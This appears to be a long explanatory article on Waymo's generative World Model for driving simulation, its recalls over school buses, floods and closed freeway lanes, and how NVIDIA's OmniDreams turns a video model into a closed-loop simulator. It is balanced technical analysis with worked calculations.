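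Language control changes the time of day or the weather, or creates a whole scene from a description. The announcement includes versions of a scene from dawn to night and in cloud, fog, rain, snow and sun. If the car handles a junction well at noon, an engineer could test it there again at night in the rain.

A prompt for snow may change only what the sensors pick up. A car travelling at 15 metres per second stops in about 19 metres on a dry road if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. On snow it might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 56 metres. Unless something in the simulator also reduces the tyres' grip, the car will stop as quickly on snow as on a dry road. Waymo may well have a separate vehicle model that does this, but the announcement doesn't mention grip.

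### Leaving the recorded route

Engineers can also start from a real drive and simulate the car taking a completely different route, which purely reconstructive simulators handle badly. Waymo shows simulations of both the original route and a new one.

On a new route, the model has to generate more of the scene without footage as the car gets further from the recording. If the recorded car passed a street but did not enter it, the recording shows only the first few metres, and the model has to fill in the rest. It might add a driveway or leave out a stop sign, so the simulation can expose weaknesses in the driving software but can't show whether the car would have been safe on the actual street.

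### From a dashcam to a full set of sensors

The model can also start from a single video filmed with an ordinary camera. It turns the video into several camera views and a lidar point cloud, as though a Waymo car had recorded the drive. Waymo shows examples from Norway, Death Valley and Arches National Park in Utah. Converting ordinary video could be the most useful feature in the announcement, because there are far more dashcams than Waymo cars, and they have recorded crashes, storms and road layouts in places where Waymo has never operated.

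Waymo writes that this process gives "the highest degree of realism and factuality" because the simulation is based on real footage. That is fair for the part of the scene the camera filmed, but a dashcam with a 120-degree lens covers only a third of the circle around the car. Some of the rest appeared earlier in the video, such as a parked van that was ahead two seconds ago and is now alongside. But the camera never filmed the far side of the van or a motorcycle coming up from behind, so the model has to generate those areas without footage. If the test is whether the car can swerve into the next lane, the result may depend entirely on a vehicle that the model added or left out.

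Even the filmed part lacks information that the sensors need. A single picture does not fix how far away things are, because the height of an object in the image is proportional to

H / Z

where H is its real height and Z its distance. A car 1.5 metres high at 20 metres looks as tall as a 3-metre van at 40. Knowing how big cars usually are resolves most such cases, and movement helps too, but a video alone doesn't reveal the filming car's exact speed. If the model gets the scale wrong by 10%, a pedestrian who was 33 metres away ends up at about 30. The model must also move the viewpoint from behind the windscreen to Waymo's roof, from which the sensors can see over some of the cars that blocked the dashcam's view. And it has to decide how strongly each surface would reflect a laser, which a colour video only hints at.

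*Sensor2Sensor*, a later paper by Waymo researchers (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), addresses the same problem by converting dashcam, phone and internet videos into the multi-camera and lidar logs of a chosen vehicle. According to Waymo's page on *Sensor2Sensor*, the main difficulty is the lack of paired data. To learn the conversion, a model needs many drives recorded by both a dashcam and a full set of Waymo sensors, and hardly any such recordings exist.

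The researchers made the pairs by working backwards from real Waymo logs. They used a version of Gaussian splatting for moving scenes to turn the logs into videos that look like dashcam footage. The model can then learn to produce each real sensor log from its artificial video. The reconstruction's imperfections are in the model's input but not in the data it learns to produce, which are real. A model trained on imitation dashcam videos may still do worse on real ones.

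Eleven of the 15 authors are also credited in the February announcement, including Songyou Peng of Google DeepMind. The World Model's dashcam feature may therefore use this technique or an early form of it, but the announcement does not describe how the feature works.

### A cheaper model for longer scenes

Some situations take a while to unfold, such as two drivers working out who goes first in a narrow street. Longer scenes take more compute to generate, and their quality tends to drop. Waymo has a more efficient variant of the World Model for these scenes, which it credits with a "dramatic reduction in compute". The examples include a car getting round a stopped vehicle on a freeway beside fast traffic, and a climb up a steep street among motorcyclists. Waymo plays the clips at four times normal speed, which makes brief flaws harder to spot.

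The clip at the top of the announcement also uses an efficient variant, which runs in real time according to the caption. It begins with a recording of a real vehicle driving towards the Waymo car in the wrong direction. Partway through, generated camera and lidar images replace the recording, and the Waymo Driver takes evasive action. The recording gives the model real images of the street to work from, so it only has to generate the last part.

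Waymo hasn't explained how it made the variant more efficient. Distillation is a likely method, since the company had written in December that it trains large "teacher" simulators and distils them into smaller "student" models for large-scale simulation.

Simulation speed matters because of the distances involved. At an average of 25 miles an hour, a billion miles take 40 million hours. Even if a model runs in real time, Waymo would need about 4,600 copies running day and night to simulate that distance in a year. Waymo could do this with access to Google's computers, but it would be an expensive way to simulate a lot of uneventful driving. It would make more sense to use generated sensor data only where appearance matters and to test the rest with a simpler simulation.

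### The tornado and the elephant

The announcement's gallery of rare events has 14 scenes. In one group, the car encounters a tornado, drives out of a fire, enters a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, and crosses the Golden Gate Bridge in light snow. Another group shows a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, a driver leaving the road, and a car with furniture balanced on its roof. Other scenes include an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn, and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume.

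Each clip proves that the model can produce such a scene at least once, but Waymo chose the clips, so they are little evidence of how often it succeeds. If nine out of ten attempts at an elephant came out badly, an engineer who tried 22 times would still have a 90% chance of getting at least one good clip. The model may be far more reliable than that, but readers can't tell from the gallery.

The interactive point clouds are better evidence than the videos. Readers can rotate the elephant scene, and a flat elephant or a bent road would be obvious from other angles. So the model has learned at least roughly how to make the animal solid. Nobody can tell by eye whether its flank is 10 centimetres out of place, though, and Waymo probably has no real lidar scan of an elephant in the road to compare it with. Waymo can check the model's accuracy most easily on ordinary streets, where it needs the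 model least.

### What Waymo has not disclosed

Waymo has not published the model's size, training compute, running cost, resolution, frame rate or maximum scene length. It also has not described the post-training data, which must have included lidar recordings, most likely from its own fleet.

Radar is also missing from the announcement. Waymo's cars use it alongside cameras and lidar, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) praises its ability to work through heavy rain, fog and dust, the conditions in several of the February clips. Waymo may simulate radar separately, or it may run these tests without it, in which case the simulated car would have less sensor data than a real one. The August post explains why Waymo relies on closed-loop simulation, but it doesn't name the World Model or give any figures for it.

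It is also unclear how much Waymo uses the model. In its announcement, Waymo says the Waymo Driver has covered billions of miles in virtual worlds, but not how many of those miles were simulated with the World Model. When Bloomberg asked whether Waymo had simulated encounters with stopped school buses or a mass power cut, both of which had caused its cars trouble, a spokeswoman declined to comment but said the model "can simulate virtually any scene", according to TTNews' *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026).

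The lack of an error rate is more serious. Suppose the driving software has a real failure in one run out of 1,000, and a glitch in the generated data causes a false failure in one run out of 100. About ten of every 11 failures would then come from glitches, and engineers would spend most of their time investigating events that could not happen on a road. A glitch can also hide a real failure, for example by making a pedestrian easier to detect than in life, which would leave engineers with no failure to investigate.

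The Decoder noted at the time that Waymo had released no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Later that month, Waymo told Axios that internal benchmarks show its model "embodies the highest level of realism to date" (Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026)), but it gave no score and did not name the models it had compared. Waymo also has not published the most important comparison, in which engineers would run the same software on the same route, both on a real road and in the generated version, and measure how far the two drives differ.

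## How does Waymo use simulation, and what have its cars still got wrong?

The Waymo World Model is one component of a larger system for training and testing Waymo's driving software. In December 2025, two months before it announced the model, Waymo described that system as having three parts. The Driver drives the car, the Simulator produces situations for the Driver to handle, and the Critic reviews the driving, both in simulation and on the road. In August 2026, Waymo added that the Critic checks for unsafe or illegal driving and for lesser faults such as uncomfortable braking.

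Waymo builds all three from one large AI model, the Waymo Foundation Model, and presents this as a strength. But the three may also share a blind spot. If the underlying model has never learned to recognise a certain kind of road-closure sign, the Driver may drive past the sign and the Critic may miss the mistake. Waymo acknowledges that without a discerning Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Waymo also finds faults through complaints from riders and local communities, which don't depend on the model.

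### How the Driver learns in simulation

Waymo describes two learning loops. The inner loop takes place entirely in simulation and uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Driver acts, the simulated world responds, and the Driver gains or loses points. Training then adjusts the Driver to increase the total it can expect, which textbooks usually write as

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

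where r is the number of points at each step and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that points count for less the later they come.

The Driver can learn what braking achieves only in a closed-loop simulation, where braking changes what happens next. Waymo says closed-loop simulation makes reinforcement learning possible, and gives the example of a vehicle that cuts across three lanes of a freeway.

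The points have to reflect the right priorities. Suppose the car loses one point for every second it seems to be holding up a bus, and 20 points for driving past a school bus that is picking up children (both figures are invented). If the school bus stops for 30 seconds, the car loses 30 points by waiting but only 20 by passing, so the Driver learns to pass. More realistic images wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the scoring.

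In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's recordings from real roads, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. It then tests the retrained Driver in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the fault is gone. Waymo releases the new version to its cars only after its safety process has found no unreasonable risk.

### One failure, from the road to a release

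Waymo's school-bus recall shows how long this can take, because the company had to give dates to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety. They appear in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December 2025. (Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, so a recall is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy. The cars don't have to go back to a garage.)

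In Texas, where many of the incidents took place, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. Waymo's software also had features that kept the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused no such incidents until a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on while the lights were still flashing, because the software had determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

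On 22 September a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then passed it while its stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring detected this, but the company only later recognised it as the first known case of the fault. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the cause and changed the software.

Waymo told the regulator that it had validated the fix but didn't say how. Under the procedure it describes in its posts, engineers would first retrain the Driver on a version of the event in which the car stays put. They would then vary the scene. For example, five positions for the bus, four approach speeds, six kinds of light and weather and five patterns of surrounding traffic would make 600 variants. If the Driver passed all of them, and they were a random sample of real encounters, engineers could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one encounter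 in 200. A grid of variants isn't a random sample, so the assurance would be weaker than that.

Each run also needs to continue after the car stops, because the cars had usually stopped, or begun to stop, before they went wrong. The faulty release would have passed a test that ended once the car was stationary.

On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release the fix before the next regular update. The rollout began on 5 November, 44 days after the first known event, and reached the last cars on 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing evidence that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

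The problem continued after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes a later case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

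In this case the car stopped and sent a sensible query to a remote assistant, who answered incorrectly. To catch this failure in simulation, Waymo would have to simulate the remote assistants as well as the software, and let the assistants sometimes make mistakes.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo reported that the remedy was in place, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

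### Tens of billions of simulated miles

In August 2026 Waymo wrote that the Critic reviews the millions of miles its cars drive every week, along with "tens of billions in simulation". The simulation figure could be weekly or a running total. If it is weekly, Waymo simulates at least 2,500 miles for every mile its cars drive, but if it is a running total, the ratio is closer to 40 to one. In February Waymo had reported "billions of miles" of simulated driving, which fits a growing total, but both phrases are vague.

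Mileage is a poor measure of testing. If each of the 600 school-bus runs covered 200 metres, they would add only about 75 miles to the total, but Waymo would learn more from them about how its cars handle school buses than from a million miles of empty freeway.

### A virtual human driver

The Driver may do as well as possible and still collide in simulation, for example if another car cuts in too late for anyone to avoid a crash. To judge the Driver, Waymo therefore needs some idea of what a good human driver would have done.

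Waymo judges how well the Waymo Driver avoids crashes by comparing it with ReD (Reference Driver), a computer model of a careful and competent human driver that Waymo (2026) introduced in June. The underlying research, done with the Dutch university TU Delft, appeared in *Nature Communications*. If ReD would have avoided a collision that the Waymo Driver didn't, the Waymo Driver has a fault to fix.

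An earlier Waymo model, NIEON (Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict), focused on when an alert person would react. ReD also chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both, and it can slow down before a situation becomes dangerous.

ReD is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to avoid surprise. The theory measures the surprise of an observation by how improbable it was:

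surprise = −ln p(observation)

An event that the driver thought had a 50% chance has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a 1% chance has a surprise of 4.6. The simulated driver constantly revises its beliefs about what others will do and chooses the manoeuvre it expects to keep surprise low, with a collision counted as very surprising.

Suppose the driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the car in the next lane is about to cut in. That car then drifts slightly towards the line. Drivers who are cutting in are ten times as likely to make this movement as drivers who aren't, so by Bayes' rule the chance rises to about 34%. A second such movement raises it to 84%. A careful driver might ease off after the first movement and brake after the second.

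The model also has to be as slow as a person. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the published paper, describes two mechanisms that help with this. In evidence accumulation, signs of danger build up over time before the simulated driver responds. The other mechanism, looming, is the growth of an approaching object's image in the eye. An object of width W at distance Z, approached at speed v, has an image that grows at a rate of roughly

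Wv / Z²

When a driver approaches a car 1.8 metres wide at 10 metres a second, this rate is four times as high at 20 metres as at 40. People therefore find it hard to tell from far away how fast they are approaching something.

The researchers tested their model in three very different scenarios, which is few for a general model of human driving. The neuroscientist Karl Friston called the work "a tour de force", but he created active inference, so he is not a neutral judge. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so others can check the model. The June announcement gives no results for the Waymo Driver against ReD.

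ReD is also designed for conflicts that could end in a collision. A car that illegally passes a school bus when no child is crossing causes no collision, so comparing crash avoidance would not reveal the offence. Waymo depends on the Critic to detect such violations of traffic law.

### Training, finding faults and evidence for release

Waymo uses simulation to train the Driver, to find its faults, and to help decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. An inaccurate simulator causes different problems in each of these uses.

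A simulator used for training only has to produce driving habits that also work on the road, which engineers can test afterwards. When engineers use it to look for faults, a false alarm wastes their time, but a single real failure is valuable even if the simulator is wrong about much else. Using it to support a release is much more demanding, because engineers want to draw a conclusion from the *absence* of failures. The tests then have to cover the situations the cars will meet, in roughly the right proportions, and the simulator must not make hard situations easy.

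Waymo has most clearly linked the World Model to finding faults. Its February announcement is mostly about rare events and "what if" tests. Waymo also promises "a more rigorous safety benchmark" there, which suggests that it uses the model to evaluate software, but it doesn't mention a release that depended on the results.

Waymo may well train the Driver in worlds that the World Model generates, but it has not said so outright. In February it wrote that simulating the "impossible" helps it "proactively prepare" the Driver, which could refer to training or testing. In the August post, Waymo linked the words "closed-loop simulation" to the World Model announcement and mentioned reinforcement learning in the same passage.

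Simulation in general contributes to Waymo's release decisions. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company validates winter driving with a combination of real roads, closed courses and large-scale simulation. The combination is sensible because the closed courses test cars under real physics, as they lose traction on real ice, and simulation adds variety. That variety includes events too rare to wait for, such as the snowfall in New Orleans the previous winter, which Waymo calls a once-in-100-year event.

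### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of how they respond to floodwater. On higher-speed roads, a car "may slow but not stop" for it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 6 May. The interim remedy was to keep cars away from roads and weather in which they might meet a flood. Waymo was still working on a final remedy.

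On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few lanes that traffic could still use. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars caused traffic jams. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but it still had to suspend service (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). The mayor announced that Waymo had agreed to stop service before the next storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

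### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones twice more after the company had acted on the problem. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn about closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

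Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

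In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. In one of the eight, on 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November it filed another recall over closed lanes, covering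 4,488 vehicles, and is still working on the remedy.

On the same day Waymo filed a recall over intersections where a person directs traffic. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. In August Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as its example of what the Driver understands with help from vision-language models, which interpret camera images using knowledge learned from text. The Driver also has to keep following those signals when it loses sight of the officer.

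### The crash record

Waymo's crash statistics look much better than this list of failures suggests. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer that caused any injury, regardless of fault. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 84% fewer involving cyclists. Rivers cites a more recent Waymo figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

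Waymo made the comparison itself and names no individual authors. In the same post, Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transport research institute, says that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions and that the method reflects "significant attention" to making the comparison fair.

The percentage for serious crashes is much less certain than the one for all injury crashes, because it rests on far fewer crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 47 serious crashes, which implies that they had about three where human drivers would have had about 50. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, even if the human figure were exact. For all injury crashes, Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 707, which implies about 155 against an expected 860.

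Waymo can have both a good crash record and repeated recalls because most of the failures behind the recalls didn't cause crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed lanes in November. A car that drives through a construction zone at speed but hits nobody endangers workers without raising the injury rate. In January 2026, within the period the statistics cover, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and both federal agencies are investigating.

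### Would a better simulator have caught these faults?

Realistic sensor data help most when a car has failed to recognise something. The closed ramps in Phoenix are an example. A generative simulator could show the Driver the same signs at night, in fog or half hidden behind a truck. (It would have to get the wording on the signs right, which is a known weakness of Genie 3.)

In the original school-bus fault, though, the cars recognised the bus but misjudged whether they were in its way. A much simpler simulator, with boxes for vehicles and a label for an extended stop arm, could probably have exposed this fault if somebody had run the right test for long enough. The closed-lane recall in June involved both wrong priorities and poor recognition, and Waymo hasn't explained how much each contributed.

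The flood is the most instructive case because Waymo had published a simulated flood in February, ten weeks before the accident in San Antonio. That clip showed a suburban cul-de-sac, where cars drive slowly, but the defect appeared on faster roads. A Driver that stops for water in a cul-de-sac may only slow down for it on a 40-mile-an-hour road, so Waymo could have run the February scene many times without finding the fault.

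Even on the right road, the test's outcome depends on physics that the sensors can't record. A car floats when it displaces its own weight in water. For a two-tonne car with an underside of nine square metres, the water must rise about 22 centimetres above the underside, or perhaps 40 centimetres above the road. Muddy water can look much the same at 20 centimetres deep as at 50. If the simulator renders the water convincingly but lets the car drive through it as though the road were dry, a Driver that carries on will seem to have done well.

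The test also needs a sensible definition of success. A car that always stopped for standing water would have been safe in San Antonio, but it could block a usable lane, as the car on Oak Street did. What the car should do depends on the depth of the water, the space around it and whether other vehicles are getting through.

None of this shows how good Waymo's simulator is overall, because the public sees only the faults it missed and Waymo has not published how many it catches. Even if simulation caught 99 of every 100 faults before release, the remaining one would still end up in a recall notice. The good crash record is not enough to judge the simulator by either, since it also reflects the sensors, the Driver's caution and the company's decisions about where and when to operate.

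### Should real failures come before invented scenes?

This record is a good reason for Waymo to put more effort into turning real failures into tests than into inventing rare scenes. A real failure is known to be possible, comes with a full sensor recording, and can expose a mistake nobody had thought of. An engineer listing dangers might well include a tornado, but would be much less likely to include a car that stops for a school bus and then decides it is blocking the bus.

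Waymo's cars are also far more likely to meet badly placed cones than an elephant. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so the 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November work out at roughly one every 2 million miles, even with city driving included.

Waymo itself supports this view. The last of its ten lessons from August is that there is no substitute for driving without a human in the car, because it reveals situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". A world model learns from existing video and tends to produce what is typical, so it could easily leave out an unusual detail that would confuse a car.

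One objection to waiting for failures is that it makes the public take part in the company's tests. That may be tolerable when a car blocks a lane, but not when the first failure could kill a child, however rare such a failure is. Waymo also argues in its fifth lesson that companies should use simulation to find some rare events first, because nobody can find all of them on the road.

A second reply is that a company can learn too narrowly from each failure. Waymo changed its procedures after the incidents at closed ramps in Phoenix, but a month later its cars drove between cones in California. It updated the software in June, and the cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether the autumn incidents had the same causes. But if it did test the June update on recreations of the earlier failures, passing those tests didn't keep the cars out of closed lanes.

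The second reply is stronger, but it is a better argument for inventing scenes close to the real failures than for inventing tornadoes and elephants. After the events in May, for example, engineers could have moved the cones, removed a few, changed the signs, added a police car and put a fast truck in the next lane. The World Model's layout and language controls seem well suited to this work. The accuracy of its generated data is also easiest to check for these scenes, because each can be compared with a recording of a similar real one.

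## How can a general video model be turned into a driving simulator?

Waymo explains its adaptation of Genie 3 in a single sentence, but NVIDIA has published the details of a similar project. In June 2026 NVIDIA released OmniDreams, a model that generates what a car's cameras would record while a driving policy steers through a simulated scene. The technical report, *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, describes the training data, the loss functions and the speed on specific hardware. Waymo's engineers may have worked quite differently, and they also had to produce lidar, which OmniDreams does not. But both companies had much the same starting point. A general video model usually generates whole clips at once, slowly and without precise controls, and all of this has to change before it can test a car.

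### The models and software behind OmniDreams

Cosmos is NVIDIA's family of general world models. OmniDreams started as Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a video generator, and has 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A newer generation, Cosmos 3, came out in the same month. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a single network that takes in and produces text, images, video, sound and actions, so it can answer questions about a scene, generate the scene, or choose a robot's next movement. NVIDIA offers it with 16 billion or 64 billion parameters, and used the smaller version to build its November 2026 simulator, which generates lidar data.

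A video generator does not keep track of where the cars are or whether two of them have collided. For that, NVIDIA uses AlpaSim, an open-source research simulator. AlpaSim runs physics, traffic, the driving policy and the camera images as separate programs that exchange messages over a network, so an engineer can replace one without changing the others. The images normally come from NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction-based simulator, but NVIDIA's researchers replaced it with OmniDreams.

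The driving policies, called Alpamayo, are vision-language-action models. They take in camera images, write out their reasoning in words, and plan a path. Alpamayo 1.5, the version used in most of the OmniDreams tests, has about 10 billion parameters. Alpamayo 2 Super, built on part of Cosmos 3, came out in August 2026, and the compact Alpamayo 2 Edge followed in October.

### Why does a chip company give this away?

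Anyone can download the code and trained weights of OmniDreams, and AlpaSim is also free. Cosmos 3 comes with code, weights, synthetic training data and a benchmark under an open licence. The licence for Alpamayo 2 Super allows carmakers and truck manufacturers to adapt the model and sell the result, according to the Chinese news item *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署* from 钛媒体.

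Most of the real driving data behind these models is not open. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a research group's post about its own open driving policy, points out that NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 1 but neither the 80,000 hours of driving it was trained on nor the training recipe. NVIDIA has published the recipe for OmniDreams, but a competitor would still need a comparable collection of annotated video to repeat the training.

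NVIDIA's stated reason for releasing open models is that customers can adapt them to local data and run them on infrastructure they control (Briski, 2026, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*). It also has a commercial reason, since it sells the many processors a company would need to adapt a Cosmos model, simulate millions of miles with it and run an Alpamayo policy in its cars. NVIDIA optimised Alpamayo 2 Edge for its own in-car computer. Waymo sells rides, so a good simulator is worth more to it if competitors don't have one.

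### The driving data

NVIDIA trained OmniDreams on two collections of recorded drives from 15 countries in Europe, Asia and North America. The larger has 16,600 hours in 3 million 20-second clips and is meant to make a general video model good at generating road scenes. The smaller has 4,944 hours in 1.14 million clips. It includes detailed maps and the 3D position of each vehicle and pedestrian that NVIDIA's software detected, so it is suited to teaching the model to follow instructions.

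A random sample of driving would contain far too much straight motorway, so NVIDIA's team thinned out near-identical clips. They then used a video search tool to find under-represented conditions, such as construction zones and unusual weather, and gave them extra weight. Another AI model wrote captions in three lengths for every camera, from about 40 to about 200 words, so that OmniDreams would respond to both short and long prompts.

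### Steering with a drawing

The annotations supply the precise controls that Genie 3 lacks. Ordinary graphics software draws a sparse picture of the scene layout, which NVIDIA calls a world-scenario map, for every camera and frame. Lane lines, crossings, signs and signals appear as coloured lines and shapes, and road users appear as boxes shaded to show which way they face. The network receives this drawing with the noisy video and has to produce a street that matches the drawing. A text prompt sets the weather and light, and a single starting picture sets how the place looks.

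The tested car's movements reach the OmniDreams network through the same drawing, not as steering angles or brake pressures. AlpaSim works out where the car will be, and the software draws the map as seen from there. Suppose the tested car brakes, so that the car in front is 21.5 metres away instead of 20. The software draws the box for the car in front 7% smaller, and the network only has to fill it with a convincing car. The drawing's geometry is therefore exact, but the network can still fail to follow it.

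NVIDIA added a network component that reads the drawings and set its initial weights to zero. It therefore had no effect at first and could not disrupt what the model had already learned, and its influence grew gradually during training. The clips at this stage lasted about three seconds, and later about six.

The drawings cause problems with unusual objects, which a generative simulator should be good at. If an engineer paints an elephant into the starting picture, the map has no box for it, so the network's inputs contradict each other. The result is often a distorted animal that moves oddly. NVIDIA addressed this by training another version of OmniDreams with the boxes for moving objects removed at random, so that the network learns to continue an object's movement from the pictures alone. This works in the published examples. But without a box, AlpaSim presumably has no position for the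 elephant either, and would have difficulty detecting whether the car hit it.

### The training loss

For most of the training, NVIDIA used a loss function known as flow matching, a close relative of the noise-estimating loss in ordinary diffusion:

L = E[ ‖u_θ(x_t, t; c) − v_t‖² ]

where x_t = (1 − t)x + tε and v_t = ε − x.

Here x is a real clip in compressed form, and ε is random noise of the same size. The number t, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture x_t, which is the clean clip at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. Everything else the network receives, such as the prompt, the starting picture and the drawings, is c. The network u, with parameters θ, must estimate v_t, the difference between the noise and the clip. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared errors over the whole clip, and E is the average over many clips, noise samples and values of t.

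If one number in the clip is x = 2, with ε = −1 and t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25 and the right answer is −1 − 2 = −3. If the network receives 1.25 and correctly estimates −3, subtracting 0.25 × (−3) from 1.25 gives the original 2.

With perfect estimates, one such step would turn noise into video. But when t is close to 1, the network's input is almost all noise, and a vast number of clips could have produced it. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all those clips, which is a blur. Diffusion therefore takes many small steps, often dozens, which NVIDIA had to reduce to two.

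### Several cameras on one street

OmniDreams has a single-camera version and a four-camera version. The four-camera version generates synchronised views, with a wide and a telephoto view ahead and one view to each side. General video collections contain few clips filmed sideways from a moving car, so NVIDIA first trained the model on separate clips from all four positions, with a learned label for each camera, and then linked the views.

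The link is a form of attention, in which each patch of a picture gathers information from other patches. The simplest design would let every patch draw on every other patch in all views and at all times, but the computation needed rises steeply. Four cameras and eight time steps give 32 pictures, which make 32² = 1,024 pairs. OmniDreams uses two operations that need less computation. In one, a picture draws on other moments from the same camera, which gives at most 4 × 8² = 256 pairs. In the other, it draws on the other cameras at the same moment, which gives 8 × 4² = 128 pairs. The total is at most 384, a little over a third of 1,024. The reduction grows with the number of cameras and time steps, and *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* puts it at nearly tenfold for 11 cameras and 100 time steps.

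OmniDreams has no direct link between one camera's view at one moment and another camera's view at a later moment. If a cyclist leaves the left-hand view and enters the front view a moment later, information about the cyclist has to pass from the left camera to the front camera at one moment, and then forwards in time. The drawings also help, since they show the cyclist's box in the right place in every view.

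### Making the model generate forwards

To make the model usable in a closed loop, NVIDIA added a mask that stops every frame from drawing on later ones.

The mask alone was not enough. In ordinary training, all the frames in a clip have the same amount of noise. In a running simulator, the past frames are finished and only the new ones are noisy, a combination the network was never trained on. Diffusion Forcing, a training method from earlier academic work, solves this by giving each frame its own random noise level, so the single t in the loss function becomes a list with one value per frame. Training then covers many combinations of noise levels, including an almost clean past followed by a noisy present.

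The annotated clips were too few for the training this conversion needed, so NVIDIA's researchers first ran it without drawings on the 16,600 hours, then added the drawings and continued on the annotated clips. For the simulator they published in November, they replaced Diffusion Forcing with teacher forcing, in which the past frames are always clean frames from a real recording.

### Training on its own output

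At this point the model generated frames in the right order, but it was still slow and its errors still built up. The last stage, Self Forcing, dealt with both problems.

In training, the model predicts new frames from real recorded ones, but in a simulation it predicts them from frames it generated itself. It has not been trained to correct its own errors, such as a kerb drawn slightly out of place. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

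In Self Forcing, the model generates a whole clip during training, with each group of frames based on its own earlier ones. The loss applies to the whole clip, so drift that appears only near the end also raises it. Even a weak correction can keep drift small. In the earlier example, a kerb drifted one millimetre per frame and ended up 1.44 metres out of place after a minute. If the network also removed 5% of the displacement in the previous frame, the error would stop growing at 20 millimetres, where the correction equals the one millimetre of new drift in each frame.

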